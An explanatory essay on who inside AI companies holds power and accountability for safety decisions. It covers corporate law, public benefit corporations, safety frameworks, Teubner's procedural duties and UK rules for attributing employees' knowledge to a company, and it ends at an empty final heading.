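# Who answers for safety decisions inside AI companies: corporate responsibility and the company's internal constitution

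## Companies, safety decisions and what accountability requires

Corporate responsibility for AI safety concerns who, inside a company that builds advanced AI models, has the power to make decisions that could lead to severe harm, and who must answer for them afterwards. The leading developers of these models are companies or parts of companies. Their engineers, managers, advisory groups, executives and directors share the work of training a model, testing it, judging the results and releasing it, and rules give each of them certain powers and duties. Some of these rules are in legal documents, and others are habits that the staff know. Together they make up the company's constitution, which is different from a "constitution" that a developer writes to guide an AI model's behaviour. The legal theorist Gunther Teubner argued in the 1980s that corporate responsibility is a problem of the company's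 constitution.

### The company and the people who act for it

Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, list five features that business corporations share across market economies: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management under a board, and ownership by investors. Legal personality means that the company can own assets, make contracts, sue and be sued separately from the people who own or run it. Limited liability means that the company's creditors can claim against its assets but not those of its shareholders. Armour and colleagues defend this rule for people who chose to deal with the company and could bargain over terms. They are much less sure of it for strangers injured by the company's negligence, who could well include the victims of an AI accident.

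A company can also own other companies, called subsidiaries, each a legal person with its own assets. Firms use subsidiaries to keep lines of business separate. As a result, the company whose staff made a decision may not be the one that holds the money.

The founders create a company by filing a charter with the state. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the charter fixes the classes of shares and may also define and limit the powers of directors and shareholders. Delaware's law matters because 67.7% of the Fortune 500 are incorporated there, according to the state's own page *Facts and Myths*.

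Shareholders elect the board of directors, and the Delaware Code puts the company's business under the board's management or direction. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director without cause. The company's charter can change all of these defaults. It can let one class of shares elect particular directors, give some directors more votes than others, or give board powers to other people.

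Directors appoint officers, such as the chief executive, to run the company from day to day. The officers start and carry out business decisions, and the board monitors and ratifies them. Armour and colleagues regard this separation as a check on the quality of the officers' decisions. A board can also delegate work to a committee made up only of directors, which may use nearly all of the board's authority within its remit. A safety group made up of staff, whatever it is called, has only the powers that the board or the executives give it, and they can usually take those powers back.

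This sort of delegation depends on employees reporting back to those who gave them authority. Directors cannot read every test result, so Delaware law protects those who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, adds that directors should critically read what management gives them. Still, a director who receives a misleading report and has no reason to doubt it may have done nothing legally wrong.

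### The public benefit corporation and the safety framework

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both PBCs. The form allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does not require them to. Under the Delaware Code, the balancing requirement creates no duty to the outsiders whose interests directors weigh, and a balancing decision is proper if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balance (in a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less). The company must report to shareholders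 on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

A safety framework is a developer's published document saying which model capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards they require and who decides. Its core is a set of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, under which the developer applies a given safeguard or stops if a model reaches a given capability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The research organisation METR compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large developers to write, publish and follow one, and *Evaluating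 AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's code of practice for AI also draws on them. The company still writes its own framework, however, and can change it. In early 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development, as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework that August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even updated frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide.

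### Safety decisions, from the first training run to release

A safety decision is a decision, where severe harm is at stake, to start, continue, pause or resume training or testing a model, to use it inside the company, or to release it. Release gets the most attention, but it comes last. Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 provide examples of the earlier decisions.

- Training: a developer decides whether to begin a run, let it continue, stop it or start it again. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models. Its largest planned run of this type was still on hold at that point, according to the statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*.
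- Testing and research: an experiment can itself do damage if the model is able to run code or reach other computers. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code.
- Internal use: staff often work with a model before anyone outside does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI then paused access to it.
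- Release: the developer chooses who gets the model, when, and with what safeguards. There are steps between yes and no. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have released models to selected partners first and slowed the release of others, as Axios reported.

People at very different levels of the company also make these decisions. Under the monitoring rules described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), an automated alert goes to internal safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run. No director or chief executive needs to take part, and the deadline leaves little time to involve one.

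Written rules do not always cover the stages before a model's release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, applies its risk process to models released outside the company and only in some cases to internal use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* goes further and requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the framework's highest capability threshold. Anyone who wants to know who was allowed to make a particular decision must first find out which document, if any, covered it.

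### Power, duty, responsibility, accountability and liability

Arguments about who answers for a decision often confuse power, duty, responsibility, accountability and liability. A power is the ability to make something happen, such as a board's ability to dismiss the chief executive. A duty is something a person must do, such as a director's duty to study the material facts before voting. The duties of directors and officers to act loyally and carefully for the company are called fiduciary duties. Responsibility means that a task, and the blame if it goes badly, belongs to a particular person. A developer might name one manager as the "risk owner" for cyberattacks, which makes managing that risk the manager's job. Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences, as a chief executive does before a board that can cut executive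 pay. Liability is a legal consequence that a court or regulator can impose, such as a court order requiring a director who took company money to pay it back.

A person can have power over a safety decision and a duty of care without being liable for damages. Delaware directors owe this duty, but *The Delaware Way* explains that courts step in only for gross negligence, and that a company's charter can free directors from paying damages even then. The charter cannot free them from damages for disloyalty. So a director with power over a release could neglect the duty to be informed about it and owe no damages, though shareholders could still vote that director out without going to court.

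### Accountability as a relation

"Accountability" is the least precise of the five terms because people also use it as praise. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave it a narrower meaning in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor, which may be a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify some conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the definition also fits companies fairly well. In a later article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, he called this accountability as a mechanism, as opposed to accountability as a virtue.

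Scholars have disagreed over whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability, since some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them, arguing that an actor who faces no possible sanction is only supplying information. The sanction need not be imposed, and it need not be a legal one. Fines, forced resignations, ruined reputations and vetoes all count. The forum also doesn't have to impose the sanction itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose bad management and leave parliament to act.

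This definition excludes several things that companies like to call accountability. Publishing information is transparency, which helps a forum do its work, but publishing a safety framework holds nobody to account until a specific body examines the company's conduct against it. Consulting outsiders before a decision is participation. Giving orders or setting budgets is control, and a board can do both without ever asking an executive for reasons.

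Accountability in this sense mostly comes after a decision, which is a problem when the decision could do severe and irreversible harm. Part of Bovens's answer is that people who expect to be questioned adjust their conduct in advance. A forum can also demand reasons beforehand, as parliamentary committees do when they question ministers before a European council. A board that hears the case for releasing a model before the release can still stop it. After the release, the board can withdraw the model or punish someone, but it cannot undo harm already done.

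Four questions follow from the definition, and they apply to any division of powers inside a company:

1. Who may decide? The answer identifies the actor, who may be a committee or an engineer on shift as easily as a chief executive.
2. Who must be told? A forum can ask nothing about a test result that never reached it.
3. To whom must they give reasons? There has to be a particular person or body that is able to question the answer.
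4. What can happen to them? This covers dismissal, loss of pay, a veto or a lawsuit, and who has the power to bring each of these about.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model. An engineer tests the safeguard that should stop the model from helping with cyberattacks, and the safeguard fails. The engineer reports this to the head of safety, who knows that the launch date matters. The head of safety rewrites the finding as "some remaining weaknesses, work in progress" and sends the report to an advisory group of three senior staff.

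Under its rules, the group should recommend release only if the answer to each of three questions is yes. It votes on them one at a time.

| | Were the tests thorough enough? | Are the safeguards strong enough? | Could the company withdraw the model in time? | Own view on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
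| Group | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Recommends release |

Every question passes by two votes to one, so the group recommends release, even though each member would have refused if deciding alone. The chief executive reads and approves the recommendation. A board committee receives a briefing the following week, when the model is already in use.

The chief executive had the formal authority to decide, but news of the failed test got no further than the head of safety, whose edit determined what everyone else could consider. The chief executive gave reasons to the board committee too late for it to prevent anything. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive could dismiss the head of safety, but neither knows there is anything to ask about.

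If the model then does serious damage, an outside forum faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed that it is hard to say who should answer. The forum could hold the company to account without finding out who did what, but then the head of safety would not have to answer. It could start at the top, with the chief executive, who approved the release relying on a report that hid the failure. It could hold all members of a body answerable for what the body did. Bovens thinks this suits only special cases such as small collegiate bodies, and here it would make three people answer for a recommendation that none of them would have made alone. Or it could judge each person by their own contribution, which Bovens considers the most morally adequate approach. For that it would need the engineer's original result, the head of safety's changes to the report and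 a record of all nine votes.

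## Responsibility as a matter of company constitution

One response to the invented case is to look for the person at fault. Another is to ask why the company's rules let the head of safety decide what their superiors would learn, and to use the law to change those rules. Gunther Teubner took the second approach in a 1983 working paper, *Corporate responsibility as a problem of company constitution*, and developed it for the duties of directors and managers in a 1985 chapter, *Corporate Fiduciary Duties and Their Beneficiaries*.

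### Whom managers serve

Two American law professors, Adolf Berle and Merrick Dodd, debated in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1931 and 1932 whom company managers should serve. Both saw that ownership of large companies had separated from control, since scattered shareholders owned them and managers ran them. Berle argued that managers hold their powers in trust for the shareholders, and that the law should not let them stop pursuing profit. Dodd wanted managers to hold those powers in trust for employees, consumers and suppliers as well.

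Berle was less attached to shareholders than this suggests. Moncrieff, in *‘Creabimus!’ Creatively re-thinking the corporation and the social contract*, points to the last chapter of *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, which Berle wrote with Gardiner Means in 1932. Berle and Means expected managers to become neutral experts who would balance the claims of many groups. They kept shareholders first for the time being because nobody had yet worked out a convincing system of obligations to the community.

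Many scholars of law and economics also put shareholders first, but on different grounds. Watson (2023), in *The Company and its Constituents*, describes their contractual model, in which the company is just a set of contracts, the shareholders own it and the directors act as their agents. Watson prefers an entity model, in which the company is separate from its shareholders and gets its legal personality and limited liability from the state. But the contractual model has advantages. Directors have one standard to meet, and shareholders can judge whether they have met it. Employees, lenders and customers can negotiate their own protection. The model also explains how founders can commit a company to safety. They write the commitment into the charter, and investors who dislike it can pay less for their shares or choose not to invest.

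The contractual model works least well for people who never agreed to anything, the same group for whom Armour and colleagues doubted the case for limited liability. A patient whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack planned with an AI model had no contract to negotiate. A defender of the contractual model would answer that this patient should rely on regulation and on tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. Teubner's case for changing the company from within therefore depends on showing that these outside remedies are inadequate.

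### Lawsuits in America, seats in Germany

Teubner thought Berle and Dodd had both framed the question too narrowly. They asked which people managers should serve, and assumed that courts would enforce the answer as they enforce a trust. By the 1980s the United States and Germany had tried two different ways of making companies take account of outsiders.

The American approach was to adjust directors' duties. Henry Ford had announced that the Ford Motor Company would stop paying special dividends and spend the money on cheaper cars and more jobs. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered the company to pay more to its shareholders, reasoning that a company exists mainly for their profit. Courts later relaxed this rule. In 1953 the New Jersey courts let a manufacturer, A.P. Smith, give money to Princeton University, and in 1958 a Utah court upheld a railway's gift to a charitable foundation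 because the goodwill would benefit shareholders in the long run.

Teubner observes that these cases only allowed directors to consider the public. Almost nobody can make them do it, so the change mostly gave managers more freedom. There were two weak exceptions. Shareholders could sometimes sue directors whose lawbreaking had cost the company money, and investors could demand some disclosure on social issues. Directors of a public benefit corporation must consider the public, but outsiders still cannot enforce that duty, so most of this criticism also applies to Anthropic and OpenAI.

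Germany first tried a broad duty in a 1937 statute, which required managers to run the company for the good of the enterprise, its workforce and the common welfare of the people and the empire. The supervisory board could in theory have dismissed managers who ignored this duty, or the company could have recovered damages from them, but in practice the clause had no effect. Parliament left it out of the 1965 statute, and its association with Nazi ideas of leadership discouraged lawyers from building on it.

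Representation changed German companies far more. A large German company has a management board, which runs it, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. A 1976 law gave employees' representatives half of the supervisory seats in the largest companies. Lawyers came to see the company as a coalition of groups, with an interest of its own. This "enterprise interest" (*Unternehmensinteresse*) was supposed to guide the board when the groups disagreed.

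A legal duty lets a court examine managers' decisions afterwards, while a seat for representatives lets them question and pressure managers beforehand. In Bovens's terms, the forum where managers answer for their decisions is a courtroom in the American model and inside the company in the German one. Teubner concluded that duties and seats need each other. Representatives need a right to honest information and a fair hearing, and a duty is of little use if nobody is in a position to notice when managers break it.

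### Why interest groups, conscience and regulation fall short

Teubner objects to giving every affected group a seat on the board, because this pluralist approach has no way of deciding which groups deserve seats or how much weight each should have. Company policy would then follow whichever groups were strongest. In an AI company, investors want revenue, customers want the new model, and employees who own shares may want both. If all three had seats, the board could vote unanimously for an early release. The people most at risk from misuse of the model would have no seat, because they don't yet know they are the ones at risk and have no organisation to speak for them.

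He is even less impressed by appeals to managers' consciences, which make a company's safety depend on who happens to be in charge. Managers who give up profit for the public good act against all their other incentives, which reward them for making money. Nobody elected them to decide what the public good is, and no court can check whether they decided well.

That seems to leave direct regulation, in which the state sets standards and punishes companies that break them. But Teubner argues that the law reacts after the event, legislators struggle to agree, officials know less than the companies they regulate, and agencies have trouble enforcing their rules. Leaving companies to the market also fails, because a company can profit from conduct whose harm falls on other people.

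The argument for corporate responsibility also depends on competition being weak enough to leave managers some choice. Under perfect competition, a company that spent more on safety than its rivals would go out of business. People disagree about how much choice AI developers have while they race each other, but OpenAI had enough to pause part of its training for two weeks.

### Making outside harm part of the decision

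Teubner wanted the law to take a middle course between regulating results and leaving companies alone. The state would force a company to build internal structures that alert its decision-makers to harm outside the company, but the decisions would remain the company's. He called this the stimulative role of law. His name for the wider idea was *reflexive law*, which *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* defines as law that installs and corrects mechanisms of self-regulation without taking responsibility for the outcome.

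Teubner argued that managers of large companies have choices that neither markets nor courts control. The state lacks the information to make those choices well. The company has the information, or could get it, but its routines filter out whatever doesn't affect its own success. In his view, the law should therefore change those routines by setting out what the company must find out, who must hear it and who can object. Outside pressure is also necessary, because he did not expect companies to reform voluntarily. He thought a threat to profits was one sanction that would work.

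Much of the theory behind this comes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described modern society as a set of specialised systems, such as the economy, law and politics, each with its own way of working. On this view a company has to make enough money to meet future needs and limit the damage it does to everything around it. Teubner thought that only the company itself could strike this balance, and only under outside pressure. A company's duties therefore protect things society depends on, and particular groups matter because they can defend those things. If an AI developer had to consult biosecurity specialists before releasing a model, for example, the duty would exist to protect public health, and the specialists would be there to make sure the developer took it seriously.

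Christopher Stone, an American law professor, had made many of the practical proposals ten years earlier in *Where the Law Ends* (1975). Hirschtick's review of the book, *Stone* (1976), summarises its account of why ordinary law has so little effect on large companies. A division judged by its own profits may not pass bad news upwards, sometimes because its staff want to protect their superiors or avoid displeasing them. When a court fines the company, the cost doesn't fall directly on the managers who made the decision. If somebody sues those managers personally, insurance or the company may pay.

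Stone therefore wanted the law to regulate how companies were run internally. A new federal commission would appoint public directors to the boards of the largest American companies (262 on a 1973 list). These directors would work half-time, have their own staff, check that the company obeyed the law and run a hotline for whistleblowers. Courts or agencies could appoint special public directors to companies that kept breaking the law, or to an industry with a serious problem, such as the health of asbestos workers. Companies would also hold hearings and write impact reports before significant actions.

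The law would also create certain jobs and define their duties. Stone pointed out that only a qualified lawyer can represent a company in court, but the company can let anyone it likes evaluate its laboratory data. People in the new jobs would be liable for failing to do their duties, on top of any liability for a harmful product. In the invented case, it might be impossible to prove after an accident that the edited report caused the damage. Under Stone's scheme, a court would only need to find that the head of safety was required to pass on failed test results and hadn't done so. Hirschtick adds that Stone expected all these reforms to achieve less if attitudes inside companies stayed the same.

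### What the procedural duties would require of an AI developer

Teubner turned the general idea into procedural duties, which concern how a company makes a decision and leave the result open. He was not writing about AI, so the demands on AI developers described here are an application of the theory.

The first duty is disclosure. Company law has long given shareholders rights to information, and Teubner wanted to extend them to other people and problems. German law already required managers to inform works councils, which employees elect, and gave a separate economic committee a much wider right to information. American law required environmental impact statements. Business secrets limit what a company can reveal, so part of the duty is to settle what it may withhold and from whom.

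An AI developer would have to report failed safeguard tests to the body responsible for a decision before that body decides. The developer could send results that would be dangerous to publish, such as details of how a model could help make a weapon, to its board or to a government institute. In the invented case, the board committee would have received the engineer's result before the launch instead of a briefing a week later.

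An audit goes further than disclosure, because the company has to collect information systematically and outsiders have to examine it. Teubner's example comes from a dispute between environmental groups and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors. The commission had required companies to disclose only their failures to meet environmental standards. In 1977, a federal court discussed much broader possible requirements, including disclosure of the environmental effects of everything a company did, its general policy, pending lawsuits and environmental spending.

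For an AI developer, the equivalent would be an auditor who could see every dangerous-capability test, including those the company abandoned or repeated. The auditor would compare the results with what the safety framework required and what the decision-makers saw. In the invented case, such an auditor would very likely have noticed the difference between the engineer's finding and the phrase "some remaining weaknesses". An auditor who saw only the final report would have learned no more than the chief executive did.

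The next duties, to justify, consult and negotiate, differ in timing and in how much power they give the other side. A company justifies a decision after making it and consults before making it. In a negotiation, it has to seek an agreement. German law gives works councils a range of such rights, from information, hearings and consultation to vetoes and a requirement of consent. Teubner thought that the force of these duties depends mainly on what the other body can do to the company. Courts would have a smaller role, enforcing a duty to act in good faith, which includes giving reasons for one's arguments.

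A duty of justification would require a chief executive who released a model over an advisory group's objections to give the board written reasons. A duty of consultation would require the company to ask, for example, outside cybersecurity specialists for their views while it could still change the model or the release date. A duty of negotiation could require the company to delay the release until an independent committee agreed. Bovens would class consultation as participation rather than accountability, because the specialists cannot judge the company or impose consequences on it. The duty of justification comes closest to accountability, provided that the board can punish the chief executive or reverse the decision.

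The duty to organize applies even where no committee or auditor exists yet. It was developed to close a gap in German tort law. Under section 831 of the Civil Code, an employer is liable for harm that an employee wrongfully causes, unless it shows that it chose and supervised the employee with care. In a large company, the people at the top could often escape liability this way. The courts therefore developed duties of organization (*Organisationspflichten*), which made these leaders liable for their own failure to design an adequate system of production and control.

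Teubner wanted to make this part of the duties of a company's managers. The standard is realistic. A chief executive can't be expected to know every test result, but can make sure that failed tests reach someone with the power to stop a release. An AI developer would make a named person responsible for each severe risk, give someone the authority to halt a training run at night, write rules for using models internally before release, and let engineers report to the board without going through their own manager. If the company in the invented case had no such route, its leaders would have broken the duty even if nobody found out who edited the report. Delaware's courts later developed a related but narrower duty for directors. California's requirement that large developers write and follow a safety framework is also partly a duty to organize.

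Stephen Bottomley, an Australian company lawyer, proposed a later version of the constitutional approach in *The Constitutional Corporation* (2007). He compared companies with political bodies and argued for three principles. Accountability requires a division of power, so that the board and the shareholders' meeting can check each other. Deliberation requires decision-makers to discuss their reasons openly. Contestability means members of the company can challenge a decision, in a meeting or in court. Bottomley was mostly concerned with shareholders as members of the company, while Teubner was more interested in harm outside it.

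In the invented case, the advisory group never discussed the release as a whole. This is a fault under Bottomley's second principle, and better disclosure would not have fixed it. One conversation about the whole release, or a final vote, would have revealed that all three members opposed it.

### Procedures that are only for show

A company can set up all of these procedures without changing how it behaves. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but did not define compliance. Many created special offices and written rules, which showed attention to the law but did not necessarily change how they treated their staff. Edelman's later work found that judges came to accept such offices and rules as evidence of compliance.

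Kimberly Krawiec was more critical of compliance programmes in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), finding little evidence that they prevented wrongdoing. American law nevertheless reduced companies' liability if they had one. William Laufer had argued in 1999 that this protection could make things worse, because senior managers have less reason to be careful once a programme shields the company, and blame can pass down to junior employees. An AI developer could likewise have a safety committee, a framework and a full list of risk owners without ever delaying a release.

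Teubner eventually conceded much of this in *Self-Constitutionalizing TNCs?* (2011), accepting that many of the codes of conduct that multinational companies write for themselves are public relations or an attempt to head off regulation. But some studies found that codes had improved working conditions and environmental protection. Success probably depended on conditions such as permanent monitoring by campaign groups or binding contracts with outside certifiers. This is a limited defence of internal procedures, since they seem to work best when somebody outside the company can check them.

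The same article says that a code is part of a company's constitution only if it has rules about who can interpret, change and enforce its rules of conduct. Teubner adds that these must connect with the basic principles by which the company governs itself. The test is part of a broader theory of constitutions outside the state, which *Societal Constitutionalism* (Golia and Teubner, 2021) sets out in full. AI safety frameworks meet the test unevenly, since the Future of Life Institute found unclear lines of authority in some of them.

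Companies are most likely to adopt empty procedures where the law rewards them simply for having a procedure. Regulators could instead look at what the procedure has done. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing training runs is fairly easy to check this way, because an auditor could compare the alerts with the pauses. An advisory group's work is harder to assess. If the group has never recommended against a release, the models may all have been safe, or its members may have learned what answer the company wants.

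### Managers who answer to everyone

Berle replied to Dodd in 1932 that managers should keep serving shareholders until someone could offer a clear and enforceable set of duties to other people. Otherwise, managers would answer to nobody. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita revived the argument in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). If directors may weigh everyone's interests as they see fit, they can defend almost any decision. Their pay and jobs still depend largely on shareholders, so they have little reason to help others at shareholders' expense. Bebchuk and Tallarita also worried that the promise of kinder companies would make legislation seem less necessary.

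Teubner shared the concern about vague duties to many groups and proposed making the duties specific. For each problem, the law would create a body with defined powers, a procedure and a standard of liability. A board told to serve humanity answers to no one in particular, but the law could make it answer to an independent safety committee by requiring it to give the committee its reasons before releasing a model.

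This answers Berle's objection better than it answers Bebchuk and Tallarita's. If shareholders alone can appoint, pay and remove the directors, a safety committee can ask excellent questions and still be overruled on every important decision. The committee needs a power that the shareholders or the chief executive cannot simply take back, such as a veto written into the charter. Becoming a public benefit corporation does not create such a power.

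### Rules about process and rules about harm

Moncrieff's more basic objection is that, since the 1980s, legislators have increasingly asked companies to consider, report on and investigate the harm they do instead of telling them to stop. People affected by a company must then create the pressure that is supposed to make it change, often with little time, money or information. In 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto destroyed two 46,000-year-old rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Australia, although it had long-standing agreements with the Aboriginal owners and had promised to consult them. Resignations from the board, reparations and an apology came only after the public found out.

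Moncrieff's main example is P&O Ferries, which dismissed 786 crew members in the UK without notice in March 2022. The law required the company to consult the unions first, and its chief executive told a parliamentary committee that there was no doubt about this and that the company had chosen not to. The company offered compensation that its lawyers considered comparable to what the crew would have received under the law, and the authorities decided against criminal charges. Moncrieff thinks the company treated the law as a business cost.

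The case fits the objection imperfectly, because P&O broke a procedural duty that already existed, and better enforcement might have been enough to stop it. But it does show that a duty to consult does little to restrain a company that can afford to ignore it. Delaying an AI release could cost enough to tempt a company to ignore such a duty too.

Moncrieff also argues that officials who supervise only procedures gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge results, and come to rely on the companies for it. There is some basis for blaming Teubner's theory for this, because Teubner hoped in the 1985 chapter that effective internal controls would replace much of the state's direct intervention. A government that acted on this hope might lack the experts it needed when the internal controls failed. However, Teubner also insisted that outside pressure must be strong, and he did not want companies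 merely to maximise profit, although critics sometimes imply that he did.

Procedural duties do not have to replace substantive ones, however. *CSR and Social Rights* (Kampourakis, 2019) compares Teubner's later theory with proposals to impose binding human rights duties on companies. If the aim is to guarantee everyone a minimum level of protection, binding duties are less exposed to capture by market interests and have a better claim to democratic legitimacy. An AI law could ban the release of any model that gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and use procedural duties for dangers that nobody can yet define well enough to ban. The ban would need procedures too, because officials could not enforce it unless the developer tested its models properly and the results reached them unedited.

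## When an employee's act counts as the company's

A law that bans dangerous releases or requires honest test records has to bind the company as well as its staff. But many offences require knowledge or intent, and a company has no mind in the ordinary sense. Courts therefore use rules of attribution, which determine when a person's act or state of mind counts as the company's.

In claims for compensation, an employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. This rule does not normally apply in English criminal law. Where an offence requires a guilty mind, the prosecutor has to show that the guilty mind was the company's.

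To compare the rules, suppose the law in the invented case contains two crimes. The false-record offence is intentionally making a false entry in a required safety record. The knowing-release offence is releasing a model while knowing that a required safeguard has failed its test. The head of safety falsified the record by rewriting the engineer's report but did not release the model. The chief executive released it without knowing about the failed test.

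### The directing mind

In September 1969 a pensioner went into a Tesco supermarket in Northwich, in north-west England, to buy washing powder that a poster offered for 2s 11d. The evening before, an assistant had found no reduced packets left, put out ordinary ones at 3s 11d and told nobody. The store manager, who was responsible for checking, had written "all special offers O.K." in the daily record without looking at that shelf. Magistrates fined Tesco £25.

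The law gave Tesco a defence if the fault was another person's and the company itself had taken all reasonable precautions, so the appeal depended on whose care counted as Tesco's. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords overturned the conviction. Lord Reid reasoned that a managing director acts *as* the company, so a guilty mind at that level is the company's. In his view, subordinates carry out orders, even if they have some discretion. A branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director ranked between the store manager and the board, so the manager's carelessness was not Tesco's.

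Under the identification doctrine, a company is guilty only if someone who is its "directing mind and will" is guilty. The board can make someone part of that directing mind by giving them full discretion to act independently of its instructions.

The closest real parallel to the head of safety is the technical manager of a paper mill in *St Regis Paper Company Ltd v R* (2011), who had falsified records of the solids flowing from the mill into a river. A jury convicted both the manager and the company of intentionally making false entries. The Court of Appeal held that the manager's intention was not the company's, because the manager reported to an operations manager, who reported to the mill's managing director, who reported to divisional managers. The directors had also written an environmental policy that gave nobody discretion to falsify records. The company had still pleaded guilty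 to fourteen breaches of its permit, which required no proof of intent.

Even a chief executive's act may not count as the company's. During the 2008 banking crisis, Barclays raised money from Qatari investors. Prosecutors alleged that the chief executive and other senior staff had secretly agreed to pay those investors an extra £322 million, disguised as fees for advice. The executives denied dishonesty, and courts later acquitted all those who stood trial. In the High Court's *The Serious Fraud Office v Barclays Plc & Anor* (2018), the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, but still refused to let prosecutors charge the bank. The executives could negotiate, but the board had kept the final decision for itself and a finance committee, which knew nothing of the secret payments. Prosecutors argued that the court should look at who had really controlled the deals, but the judge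 said that here "the form is the substance", meaning that the board's formal resolutions determined who had authority.

Under the identification doctrine, the AI developer in the invented case would probably be guilty of neither offence. The head of safety, like the mill's technical manager, answers to superiors, and the chief executive did not know.

### Why the doctrine favours large companies

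A company is safest from liability under this doctrine when only people without full authority know about a problem. If the founder of a small start-up runs the tests, reads the results and releases the model, the founder's knowledge is the company's. At a large developer, the same work passes through engineers, managers and committees, and each layer makes it less likely that bad news reaches someone whose knowledge counts as the company's.

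A company gains this advantage by delegating the work while keeping formal control at the top. If the board gave its head of safety complete discretion over testing, that person's decisions about testing could count as the company's own. The company is better protected if the board keeps a chain of supervision but nobody closely examines what is reported through it. The identification doctrine therefore gives leaders a reason not to improve supervision, which Teubner's duty to organize would encourage them to do.

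Less than six weeks after the Tesco decision, an MP complained that nobody had expected a large company to escape liability by blaming one of its managers, but the minister declined to change the law (Hansard, 1971). The British government later accepted, in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), that the doctrine had put small firms at a disadvantage because one or two directors oversee everything a small firm does.

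The judge in the Barclays case defended the doctrine, arguing that large companies delegate because no board could follow every transaction, so it would be wrong to assume that they do it to avoid blame. The judge also argued that the doctrine is fairly predictable, that Parliament can write offences that require no guilty mind, and that a fine on the company falls on shareholders who did nothing wrong. These points are reasonable, but a company that delegates for an honest reason can still learn that ignorance at the top protects it.

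### Starting from the company's constitution

Lord Hoffmann offered a more flexible account in the Privy Council's *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995). The chief investment officer of a Hong Kong fund manager had improperly used money under its management to help associates buy control of a New Zealand company. New Zealand law required an investor to disclose a large shareholding as soon as it knew it had one. The fund manager's board and managing director did not know about the purchase.

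Lord Hoffmann began with the company's constitution, by which he mainly meant its founding documents. These and company law supply the primary rules of attribution, such as a rule that a board resolution counts as the company's decision. Ordinary rules about agents and employees come next, since a board cannot vote on every purchase. If a statute requires a personal state of mind and the primary rules would defeat its purpose, a court must work out from the statute's words and aims whose knowledge should count as the company's. On this view, a company has no knowledge beyond what the rules attribute to it.

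The investment officer had authority to buy the shares, so the officer's knowledge counted as the company's. Lord Hoffmann pointed out that otherwise a board would do best to pay as little attention as possible to its investment managers. The Tesco rule creates the same incentive, and the decision removes it for one statute.

Courts sometimes look beyond a company's written constitution. The Barclays judgment discusses an earlier civil case, *El Ajou v Dollar Land Holdings*, in which a company's chairman had controlled a transaction without supervision. No board resolution had granted that control, but the Court of Appeal treated the chairman's knowledge as the company's because of how the company had behaved in practice.

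Lord Hoffmann's approach creates uncertainty. One criticism is that it may do justice in each case but gives judges and litigants too little guidance (Oxford Law Blogs, 2021). English criminal courts have also used it cautiously. In the paper mill case, a judge relied on it to rule before the trial that the manager's intention could count as the company's. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the regulations already contained offences that needed no guilty mind.

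A court following *Meridian* could therefore convict the AI developer of either offence, but only if it decided that the statute would not work otherwise. The argument is stronger for the knowing-release offence, because if only the chief executive's knowledge counted, the chief executive would have a reason not to ask about failed tests.

### American vicarious liability and collective knowledge

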